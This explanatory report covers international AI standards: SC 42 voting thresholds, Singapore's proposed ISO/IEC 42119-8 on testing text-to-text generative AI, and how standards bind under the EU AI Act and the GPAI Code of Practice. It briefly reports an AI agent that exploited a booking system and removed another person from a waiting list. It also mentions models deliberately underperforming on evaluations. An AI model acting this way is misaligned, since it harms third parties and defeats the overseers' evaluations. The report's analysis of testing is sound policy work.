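The latest official count, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), is 49 participating and 26 observing members. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. This table assumes that every participating member votes and none abstains.

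| | 31 members, 2020 | 40 members, example | 49 members, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour to reach two-thirds | 21 | 27 | 33 |
| Votes against to block a Technical Specification | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Votes against to block a full standard, if nobody else votes | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Outside votes in favour that raise the last figure to the one above it | 9 | 12 | 15 |

SC 42 has grown every year, so a vote count for a real ballot needs the current membership. Abstentions are left out of the count, so if nine of the 49 members abstain, the 40-member figures apply.

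SC 42 develops many of the standards for testing AI systems in a joint working group with SC 7, the software engineering committee. The Japanese Standards Association explains that, under a 2026 ISO decision on such groups, only participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds majority, while those of the other committee count only under the one-quarter rule. SC 42 leads the group on testing, so the count still starts with its 49 members.

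NAAIMES has ten members, but one of them, the EU, has no vote in ISO. The other nine are countries. If their national bodies were all participating members and voted together, they would be four votes short of blocking a full standard and 24 short of approving one. The 20 countries behind the September call could in theory block a draft but would need 13 more votes to approve one. These figures assume that national bodies vote as their governments wish, which the private ones in particular might not do.

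A coalition that falls short of the two-thirds majority a Technical Specification needs can change the result in several ways. Suppose 25 members vote in favour and 24 against. The supporters can win over eight opponents, which gives them 33 of 49 votes. They can persuade 12 opponents to abstain, which gives them 25 of 37. Or they can recruit 23 new participating members who all vote in favour, which gives them 48 of 72. National bodies may join a committee at any time, but recruiting 23 is plainly the hardest of the three. Persuading opponents to abstain may be easier than it sounds, because the Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expertise or agreement at home.

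With 25 votes out of 49, the coalition could also get the committee to start work on a Publicly Available Specification. That decision needs only a simple majority, plus the same five countries with experts.

A text that is blocked as an International Standard can still be published in another form. If an enquiry draft fails, the chair can put a revised version to the vote as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. A group of 13 that defeated the original would be four votes short of blocking the revised version, and a regulator might still find that version useful.

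### What happens between the votes

Most disagreements reach the working group as comments, long before the final vote. The committee stage normally has no vote. The secretariat compiles the comments and proposes what to do next, and the chair decides whether the participating members have reached consensus. If two of those members object to a proposal to move on, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting, but they have no veto. The Directives leave the judgement about consensus entirely to the committee's leaders.

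At the enquiry stage, a national body can't make a vote in favour conditional on changes to the draft, so a negative vote has some bargaining value. Suppose 35 members vote for an enquiry draft, 14 vote against and nobody else votes. The draft has 71% support but fails because 29% of the votes are negative, and the limit is one quarter. If two opponents switch sides, the next version passes by 37 to 12. The working group therefore has good reason to look for the two opponents that are easiest to satisfy. One of them might get a clause on independent laboratories rewritten, and the final count wouldn't show this.

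This kind of bargaining has to happen before the approval stage, because the rules forbid technical changes to the final draft. ISO and IEC file any new comments for the next review. A coalition that first agrees on its position when the final draft arrives can vote against the document but can't change individual clauses.

A separate rule may help coalitions that prepare earlier. While a draft is out for a ballot or committee-stage comments, members can't formally discuss it in official meetings or circulate their positions through ISO and IEC's official software. Governments that also meet elsewhere, such as in NAAIMES, can presumably keep talking there.

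Proposers can also shape a standard through its first draft. They have to make every effort to supply one, and they nominate the project leader, who does the editing unless the committee appoints someone else. Singapore gained this opportunity when it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. If a first draft says that a developer's own staff may run a test, supporters of independent testing have to persuade the group to change it. Widening a project's scope later takes a two-thirds vote, or 33 of SC 42's 49 members if they all vote.

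A small country with good experts can therefore have more influence than a large one that only votes. The working group decides by consensus, and only registered experts and occasional guests can take part in its work. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. A national body with three AI specialists can't follow them all, but it could assign all three to the testing project and be present whenever the group settles a comment. A national body without experts still has its vote, and the group has to answer its written comments, but it has nobody at the meeting to argue for a comment the group rejects.

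This has limits, because editors have to follow the group's instructions and other countries can send experts too. A delegation that wrote most of a document and won all its arguments early would still have only one vote at the end.

### Who runs SC 42 and who turns up

ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee since it was created. According to ISO, his current term runs until the end of 2027. The Directives limit chairs to nine years, so this term is presumably his last. ISO asks a secretariat about the succession 12 months before a term ends, so it should ask ANSI at the end of 2026. ANSI will nominate a candidate, who may come from another country, and two-thirds of the JTC 1 participating members that vote must approve the nomination.

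The convenors come from a wider range of countries. This table uses a list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), updated with the convenor that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) appointed to the first group for 2025–2027.

| Working group | National body of the convenor or co-convenors |
|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Ireland |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
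| Computational approaches | China |
| Testing, with SC 7 | United Kingdom (both) |
| Health | Japan |
| Functional safety | Italy |
| Natural language processing | France and South Africa |
| Conformity assessment | Switzerland and Australia |

Ireland, with about five million people, has as many of these 13 posts as the United States and China together. The two British convenors run the group that matters most for this subject. The UK also coordinates NAAIMES through its AI institute, but that doesn't show that the convenors promote the institute's methods. Convenors serve terms of up to three years, so some of those counted in this table may have been replaced.

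The new Directives make these posts easier to contest. They now require an open call for candidates whenever a convenor's term ends, according to a Japanese briefing on the changes (JISC/JSA, 2026). If more than one person stands, the candidate with the most votes wins. In a three-way contest with 49 voters, 17 votes could be enough, about half of what a coalition needs to approve a Technical Specification.

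When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, four projects went to British editors, two each to German and French editors, and one each to Indian, Japanese and Chinese editors. None of the editors was American, although Americans held the chair, the secretariat and a convenorship. The list is old and covers only reappointments, but it shows that a country can run a committee without editing its documents.

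About 250 people attend SC 42's plenary meetings, roughly half of them online, and more than 800 experts take part across the committee. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies at the April 2026 plenary. If about 35 attended, that was less than half of the 75 participating and observing members. The business plan doesn't give the number of experts from each country, which would probably be more useful than the number of national bodies for judging who can influence a draft.

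### How ITU differs

ITU's members are states. Companies can join and contribute to technical work, but governments have the final say on texts with policy implications. The State Department represents the United States in ITU, so the American position is the government's.

States also direct ITU's work. *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the secretary-general's account to the ITU Council of the agency's AI activities, follows from a resolution that member states passed at their 2022 conference. A bloc that gets a request into such a resolution can put a subject on ITU's agenda without first persuading a committee of engineers.

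ITU calls its standards recommendations. Those with policy or regulatory implications go through its traditional procedure, in which 70% of the states that reply to a consultation must agree to let a study group consider approval. The states at the study group's meeting must then approve the text without opposition, so one government can block it. A faster procedure covers most purely technical texts, and under it two governments at the meeting are needed to block approval.

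A single government can therefore block a policy text in ITU, however large the bloc supporting it. If the United States alone opposed a rule on independent testing of frontier models, SC 42 could approve it by 48 votes to one, but ITU couldn't approve it under its traditional procedure. A large bloc can still help in ITU by isolating a reluctant government and making its refusal embarrassing. It could also use ITU's category A status to propose the same project to SC 42, where it would need the usual two-thirds.

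## Following one country's proposal through an ISO/IEC committee

In April 2026, Singapore hosted SC 42's plenary meeting and announced that it had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, called it the first of its kind in a press release issued with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). By then the project had been on SC 42's programme for more than seven months and was still far from becoming a standard.

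### What the catalogues show

The document is Part 8 of the 42119 series on testing AI, which SC 42 and SC 7 write in their joint working group. Outsiders can follow its progress because ISO and many national bodies list their projects online. The prefix to a project's number and the stage code ISO assigns show how far the project has got.

| Prefix | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP (new proposal) | Members are voting on whether to start; the code is 10.20 during the vote | ISO/IEC NP 26741, April 2026 |
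| AWI (approved work item) | The committee has taken on the project; the code is 20.00 at registration | Parts 7 and 8 |
| DTS (draft Technical Specification) | The text is ready for a vote | Part 3, second draft, 2026 |
| TS, with a year | ISO and IEC have published it | Part 2, November 2025 |

The first example, from ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), concerns ways of describing AI systems for conformity assessment. Voting on it opened on 22 April, during the Singapore plenary. Part 8 had passed that stage the year before.

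The catalogues disagree about the status of Part 8. BSI's entry, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, still has the prefix "NP", which marks a new proposal that members have not yet approved. ISO listed the project as an approved work item at stage 20.00 in June 2026, and DIN, the German national body, also labelled it an approved work item in July. BSI's entry is probably out of date, but it is the most useful of the three because it includes the text of the proposal.

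DIN gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025 but doesn't explain what started then. For Part 7, DIN's start date is 15 April 2025, which *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the Serbian national body ISS, gives as the date for stage 20.00. DIN's start date is therefore almost certainly the day a project joins the committee's programme.

A marked-up final draft of Part 2, dated 26 May 2025, already lists Part 8 with almost the same scope that ISO gives today. The latest event the proposal mentions is from February 2025, so the proposer probably wrote it that spring. If the vote took the usual 12 weeks, it opened by 20 June.

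The vote count doesn't seem to be public. Registration shows that the proposal met the thresholds for new work, but not whether it passed narrowly or without opposition. The catalogues don't name an editor either, only the DIN and BSI staff who answer enquiries. The proposer nominates the project leader, so that person may well be Singaporean.

Even the proposer's identity depends on Singapore's own account, because BSI's copy of the proposal doesn't name a country. There is little reason to doubt that account, since South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which claims credit for Parts 2 and 7, describes Part 8 without claiming it. "Singapore" here means more than the government, however. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Technical Committee (AITC)* describes the group that represents the country in SC 42, and one of the group's two co-chairs works for the accounting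 firm KPMG.

It is also unclear whether the plenary decided anything about Part 8. SC 42 records its decisions as numbered resolutions. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34, all passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. No such list for April 2026 seems to be public. The press release said only that the meeting would discuss the proposal, and ISO still listed Part 8 at stage 20.00 two months later.

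ISO also states that a working group has prepared a draft of Part 8, but gives no date for it. No later stage seems to have appeared. ETRI aims for Part 7 to be published in December 2027, 32 months after its registration. At the same pace, Part 8 would come out in about May 2028.

### Text in, text out

Enterprise Singapore says Part 8 covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. ISO gives it a narrower title, "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI". These systems give written answers to typed requests.

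Singapore had a basis for making the connection to benchmarking, although ISO's abstract doesn't mention it. The proposer planned to explain how benchmarking and red teaming complement each other, and to rely on another project, ISO/IEC 23282, for much of the material on evaluating language systems. The restriction to text matters more, because generative AI also includes systems that make pictures, speech and video.

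Many frontier models accept images and sound as well as text. Suppose a model refuses 98% of typed harmful requests, but only 70% when the same words arrive in a photograph of a handwritten note. A tester who stayed within Part 8's scope would report 98%. That figure would be correct for typed requests, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of the whole model's safety.

The gap is wider for agents. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that, when asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Its written answer to the customer could have been polite and accurate, so a test of the text alone might have found nothing wrong. The same applies to the invented test on 40 company networks.

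The boundary isn't perfectly clear, because most agents issue their commands as text. The proposal also lists code generation among the uses it covers, so testing whether a model will write malicious code seems to be in scope. But the other uses are chatbots, summaries and recommendations, and the proposal doesn't mention systems that act on what they write.

According to BSI's copy, the proposer also wanted red teaming to cover only attacks made through prompts, a limit the press release leaves out. Under that limit, a developer could follow Part 8 without testing for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, or model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data.

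The narrow scope gives the working group a reasonable chance of agreeing, because text systems are common and testers already have methods for them. Singapore has dealt with agents separately at home, where IMDA launched a starter kit for testing them on 14 October 2026. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. A later ISO/IEC proposal might build on that kit, but Part 8 as registered doesn't cover agents.

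### Singapore's domestic sources

According to the press release, Part 8 builds on IMDA's AI Verify toolkit, its Starter Kit for testing applications based on language models, and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for trying out AI testing in practice. If so, a national testing programme would be shaping an international document. But the press release doesn't connect any of the three to a particular clause or method, and the proposal doesn't name them.

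For that reason, the link to the AI Verify toolkit has not been shown. The proposal names Singapore's Moonshot, but only alongside Britain's Inspect as an example of software that government institutes use. This shows that the proposer knew about Moonshot, but it doesn't establish that Moonshot's methods went into the draft.

IMDA published the Starter Kit in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). That was about four months after ISO registered Part 8 and more than seven months after the draft of Part 2 described Part 8's scope, so the published kit can't have been the source of that scope. An earlier version could have been, if IMDA had shared one, and the working group could have borrowed from the finished kit since then. Discussions in the committee may also have influenced the kit.

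No link between the kit and Part 8 has been shown so far. Both explain how to analyse and interpret results, but so would almost any testing manual. A match with the kit's list of five key risks in language models would be better evidence. If the draft of Part 8 listed the same five in the same order, with the same odd wording, and no older source had the same list, the link could become probable.

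The sandbox is the hardest of the three to assess. Singapore's experts could have learned a great deal about what goes wrong when people try out tests there, and brought that experience to the working group without copying any text. A comment citing a sandbox trial as the reason for a clause would document the link, but no such comment is public, so this link has not been shown either.

The proposer refers to a coalition more directly than to any domestic framework. To justify covering several test methods together, the proposer says this is in line with the practice of the AI safety institutes, and cites their network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute. The proposer clearly used the network's work to argue for the project, but being in line with the institutes' practice doesn't mean the approach came from them, and testers outside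 government also combine red teaming with benchmarks. The network's influence on the content of Part 8 is therefore unproven.

The standard's content could also come from companies. The proposer says that model developers want a standard and often describe red teaming in the reports they publish with their models. Another possible source is MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Until someone outside the working group can read a draft, it will be hard to separate Singapore's contribution from theirs.

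### Is it the first of its kind?

Whether Part 8 is the first of its kind depends on what "kind" means. It isn't the first ISO/IEC document on testing AI, because Part 2 came out in November 2025. It also isn't the first project on red teaming, because ISO registered Part 7, which covers only red teaming, five months before Part 8.

Part 7 applies to every type of AI system, including generative AI, as ETRI clearly expected. In August 2025, Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* gave two examples of what the method could find: a generative system providing false information, and people misusing one by bypassing its protections.

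In the proposal for Part 8, the proposer admits that ISO/IEC 23282, already under way, extensively covers the assessment of language systems, including those Part 8 is about. To deal with this overlap, Part 8 would refer to that document where possible and concentrate on the gaps.

Enterprise Singapore's claim could be true in a narrow sense, since Part 8 may be the first ISO/IEC project specifically about testing generative AI with both red teaming and benchmarks. But it is too early to call it the first standard, because Part 7 started earlier and could well be published first.

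ETRI makes similar claims, calling Part 7 the first common international standard for AI red teams and, in its newsletter, describing the publication of Part 2 as a "historic first". Readers can check such claims by asking whether the document has been published and which other documents are left out of the category in which it is said to be first.

### What the series asks testers to do

| Part | Subject | Contents |
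|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Requirements and guidance |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Guidance |
| 7 | Red teaming of any AI system | Guidance |
| 8 | Assessing text-to-text generative AI | Requirements and guidance |

ISO and IEC have published only Part 2. ISO (2025) describes Part 2's approach as risk-based, meaning that testers work out what could go wrong and then choose tests to match. It takes its rules on test processes and documentation from an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, and adds tests that ordinary software doesn't need. These include checks on training data, tests for unfair treatment of groups, inputs designed to trick the model, and tests for drift, the decline in a system's performance as the world changes.

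Part 3 is about analysing whether a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. ISO (2026) lists three methods: formal methods (which use mathematical proof), simulation and evaluation. The working group is on its second draft for a vote. In Part 7, ETRI's editor and his colleagues are writing advice on planning a red-team exercise, choosing lines of attack, and recording and reporting the findings.

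Part 8 is meant to contain requirements, so a company could fail to comply with it. But the proposer wanted those requirements to be qualitative and ruled out details such as a minimum number of prompts, which testers would have to decide for themselves. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in every 100 hostile prompts, independently of the others. A red team that tries 50 prompts has a 61% chance of finding nothing, while a team that tries 500 has less than a 1% chance. Both teams could follow Part 8 as proposed, and the first could honestly report that it had found no problem.

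Part 8 could set no minimum number of prompts but require testers to report how many they tried. A chatbot that gives medical advice needs more testing than one that summarises meeting notes, and any fixed minimum would soon look arbitrary. But Singapore says the standard will make results easier to compare, and readers can't compare the two teams' reports without knowing how many prompts each one tried.

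Neither the four scopes nor Part 2's table of contents mentions a pass mark, a threshold for dangerous capabilities or an independent checker. The table of contents does list "test coverage measures", but these concern how much a tester examined, not what result is acceptable. Part 3 is for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, so a developer could apply it to its own system. Of the seven parts of a verification requirement, the series deals mainly with the method and the evidence. Somebody else has to supply the threshold, the checker and the consequence.

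In May 2026 Singapore announced a domestic programme to accredit firms that test AI systems, with a launch planned by the third quarter. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, was to assess the firms' technical skill, standing and finances, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The programme should help companies find competent outside testers, but it doesn't oblige any developer to hire one.

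### Mistakes about the document's status

News and legal summaries of the April announcement tended to omit the word "proposed". Ler (2026), in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*, kept it in the headline but still described the project as a world first. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* repeats that "this is the first international standard of its kind", although it gives the number as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8, where "AWI" shows that the document was still in development.

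Singapore's press release omits the letters TS and calls Part 8 an international standard, but the committee registered it as a Technical Specification, which needs less agreement to pass. If ISO and IEC publish it in this form, anyone who cites it as a full standard will overstate how much support it had.

A host country's announcement is also easy to mistake for the committee's decision. Digital Policy Alert's policy-tracker entry *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026) dates the proposal to 20 April 2026, the day of the press release, although the committee had taken on the project in September 2025. It also classifies the project as a national "testing requirement" under deliberation in Singapore. An ISO/IEC specification is international and voluntary, and Singapore can't adopt one on the committee's behalf.

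These mistakes could have led a buyer who read the April coverage to put "must comply with ISO/IEC 42119-8" in a contract when there was no published text for the supplier to comply with.

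## Checking whether a standard has become a legal duty

A formal standard is voluntary until a law, contract or court ruling makes it binding, so checking whether anyone has to follow it means finding that document.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

| Route | What creates the pressure | Position of a company that ignores the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | A law orders compliance with a named standard | It breaks the law |
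| Presumption of conformity | A law sets a duty and presumes that anyone following the standard has met it | It has to prove compliance another way |
| Duty to explain | A law makes companies publish how they have considered standards | It complies if it explains itself accurately |
| Procurement | A buyer demands the standard in a tender or contract | It loses the sale or breaches the contract |
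| Reasonable care | A court or auditor uses the standard as a yardstick | It has to justify its own practice |

Direct citation is the easiest route to recognise, but its effect depends on whether the law gives the year of the edition. If a law requires compliance with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a later revision doesn't change the legal duty until the legislature updates the citation. When the law omits the year, the standards committee can change what companies have to do by revising the standard, and so can a coalition with enough votes in the committee. Some legal systems restrict undated citations for this reason.

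Courts are harder to predict. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, an appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tug companies didn't provide radios. A frontier developer that follows an outdated standard could lose in the same way. Legislatures sometimes reduce this uncertainty. Texas's 2025 AI law, for instance, offers a defence in some circumstances to companies that substantially comply with NIST's risk framework for generative AI.

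Documents other than formal standards can also be used to judge companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the practices of eight companies with the EU Code of Practice's rules on outside evaluation, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code may indicate norms that will shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. If an American judge ever treats the Code as evidence of reasonable care, it will matter to companies that have no duties under EU law.

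### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU relies mainly on the presumption of conformity. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, this presumption applies to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support EU law. The Commission must also have published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

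Bisconti and Galisai explain that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself. A company that follows a cited standard must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify its own method in detail.

The process for the AI Act began when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems (standardisation request M/613). Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and Commission-appointed consultants check the annex that maps each one to the Act. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it again and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited, so a coalition could win every vote in JTC 21 and still not get that presumption.

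This table lists the main standards under M/613. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent out for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
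| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |

The early 2026 entries come from *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and some of those drafts have probably reached a later stage since. The entry for prEN 18228 comes from the cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). An undated list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but most of these don't carry a presumption of conformity. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

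CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that it is the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Companies that follow the standard will be presumed to conform with Article 17, according to the briefing.

The Act is inconsistent about whether the presumption covers Article 17. That article is in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the sentence in Article 40 that creates the presumption mentions only Section 2. A later paragraph of Article 40, on standardisation requests, refers to a presumption for both sections. A company with a lot at stake should read the implementing decision itself.

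The legal duty that EN 18286 supports doesn't apply yet either, because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A company that tells a customer in 2026 that EN 18286 is "mandatory under the AI Act" is wrong, because the standard is voluntary and the duty hasn't started.

### Faster standards and fewer chances to change them

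JTC 21 is behind schedule, so its parent bodies have shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with a positive result at public enquiry can skip the final vote. The committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says the measure covers six of the most delayed drafts, which are due to be completed in the last quarter of 2026.

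This measure weakens the usual bargaining at the enquiry stage. If a national body supports a draft but wants a stricter clause on independent testing, the draft could be published unchanged, and the body would have to wait for a second edition. To get the clause into the first edition, the body has to have it added to the draft before enquiry or help vote the draft down. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

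On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater transparency would help anyone tracing a clause, since outsiders can rarely see who proposed it.

The Commission has also proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, clarify when the Commission can use its own "common specifications" as a fallback, and allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. If the Parliament and Council accept the change on outside specifications, a coalition's document might gain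 legal weight in Europe without first becoming an ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC standard. The reform would also ensure free access to standards that support EU law.

### Why JTC 21's standards don't settle frontier testing

The M/613 standards cover systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act regulates the models those systems are built on separately. Frontier models fall under its category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models that match the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

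If a bank buys access to a frontier model and uses it to build a tool that decides who gets a loan, the bank has provided a high-risk system and has to meet the duties that the M/613 standards support. The model's developer has different duties, including testing the model for systemic risks. Even if the bank follows EN 18286 perfectly, that doesn't show that anyone has tested whether the model can attack a power grid.

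Press coverage can blur this distinction, because both sets of rules belong to the same Act and "the first AI Act standard" sounds as if it should cover the most powerful AI. Readers can tell which set is meant by checking the article number. Articles 8 to 17 concern high-risk systems, and Article 55 concerns models with systemic risk.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

European committees can share the drafting of standards with international bodies. The Vienna Agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC with IEC. Under either agreement, one side can lead the drafting while members of both vote in parallel. If both votes succeed, the text becomes an international and a European standard.

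A European standard's number usually shows whether it came from an international text or was written for Europe. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, and prEN ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, among the supporting standards. The "ISO/IEC" in their numbers marks a shared international text. EN 18286 has no such label because JTC 21 wrote it for Europe. Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI also relies on ISO/IEC 23282, so method clauses agreed in SC 42 can enter European standards. Those standards would still need to be cited in the Official Journal to give a presumption of conformity.

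The quality management standard is an exception. ISO/IEC had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and many companies advertise certificates for it. Yet JTC 21 wrote its own standard, which Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, and the organisation decides which activities the management system covers. Article 17 requires a provider to have a system that keeps its high-risk products in line with the Act, including incident reporting and monitoring after sale. Smith explains that "quality" in the European standard means compliance. A company could run an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 system that doesn't cover the regulated product.

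Bisconti and Galisai recommend importing international clauses where possible and writing precise European ones where EU law has no international counterpart. The Act allows both. Under Article 40, participants in standardisation are to take account of existing international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". A coalition that wants its ISO/IEC text to have influence in Europe therefore has to get the text through SC 42 and then establish that it suits the Act.

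### The Code of Practice for frontier models

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols. Until one does, developers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, those that use neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

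The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* was published in July 2025, with a safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups, with six vice-chairs. The European Commission appointed these independent experts, who revised their drafts after comments from companies, civil society and others. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, is also the first author of the comparison of company frameworks with risk standards, so a researcher tracing a clause should check both the code and that comparison.

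In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs said they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. That may explain why the chapter is so demanding, since rules for a few rich developers can include requirements that would be unreasonable for a very small start-up.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Commission may give a code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act. But signing the Code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a cited standard does. The drafters warn that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

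#### What signatories promise about evaluations

Samwald and colleagues ask for evaluations with three qualities. Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test setting, which requires, for example, large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. External validity means that the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can support a claim of reproducibility by using technical evaluation standards, so any future ISO/IEC method would have an obvious use under the Code.

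Developers must try hard to bring out a model's abilities, at least as hard as the people likely to misuse it, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They also test whether safeguards hold up under attack. This testing includes several kinds of evaluation that the NAAIMES guide leaves out.

The access rules are much more specific than those in the Paris declaration. Evaluators are to have adequate access to the model, including its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough computing power and staff to investigate software bugs. The drafters say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, but they give this as an example, so a developer could argue for less.

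Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The second is for developers that search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. These developers must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

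An independent evaluator can have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This is stricter than the word "independent" alone, as used in Paris, but the drafters don't say how much reliance counts as dependence. A laboratory that gets 80% of its income from one developer plainly depends on it, while one with fifty clients can lose one and survive.

After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and their disclosure procedures generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

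Developers set the most important number, the threshold for acceptable risk, themselves. They define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, and they justify the level of risk they consider acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they can't proceed until they have reduced it. The Seoul commitments also left the threshold to companies, but these requirements add documentation and a regulator who can question the choice.

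Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed both the Code and the Paris declaration. Their promise in the declaration to support outside evaluators is limited by "existing practices and arrangements". For models on the EU market, these already include the Code, so the vague phrase has a fairly concrete meaning for these companies.

#### International sources in the Code

When developers list possible risks, they have to consider information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The text names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as NAAIMES was then called, as an example of such an initiative. The network could therefore influence risk assessments, but the text doesn't show that it has.

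The Code also requires every signatory to assess a fixed list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters say they took "international approaches" into account, as the Act requires, but they don't name a declaration or guide as the source of any of the four. Their explanation therefore doesn't establish that any particular coalition influenced the list. The Paris declaration covers the first three risks, but it came sixteen months later, so the Code could as easily have influenced the declaration.

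Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. If SC 42 publishes a good method for red teaming, a developer could use it and cite it in its report to the AI Office, but could equally choose a different method and justify it.

### When a standard for frontier models might arrive

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was postponing standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, describes JTC 21's standards as a way to meet the high-risk requirements. No published harmonised standard for Article 55 seems to exist as of early December 2026.

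The Commission has a reasonable case for waiting, because experience with the Code should show which evaluations work. But Article 55 already refers to "standardised protocols", and the longer the Commission waits, the more the meaning of that phrase depends on whatever the largest developers do.

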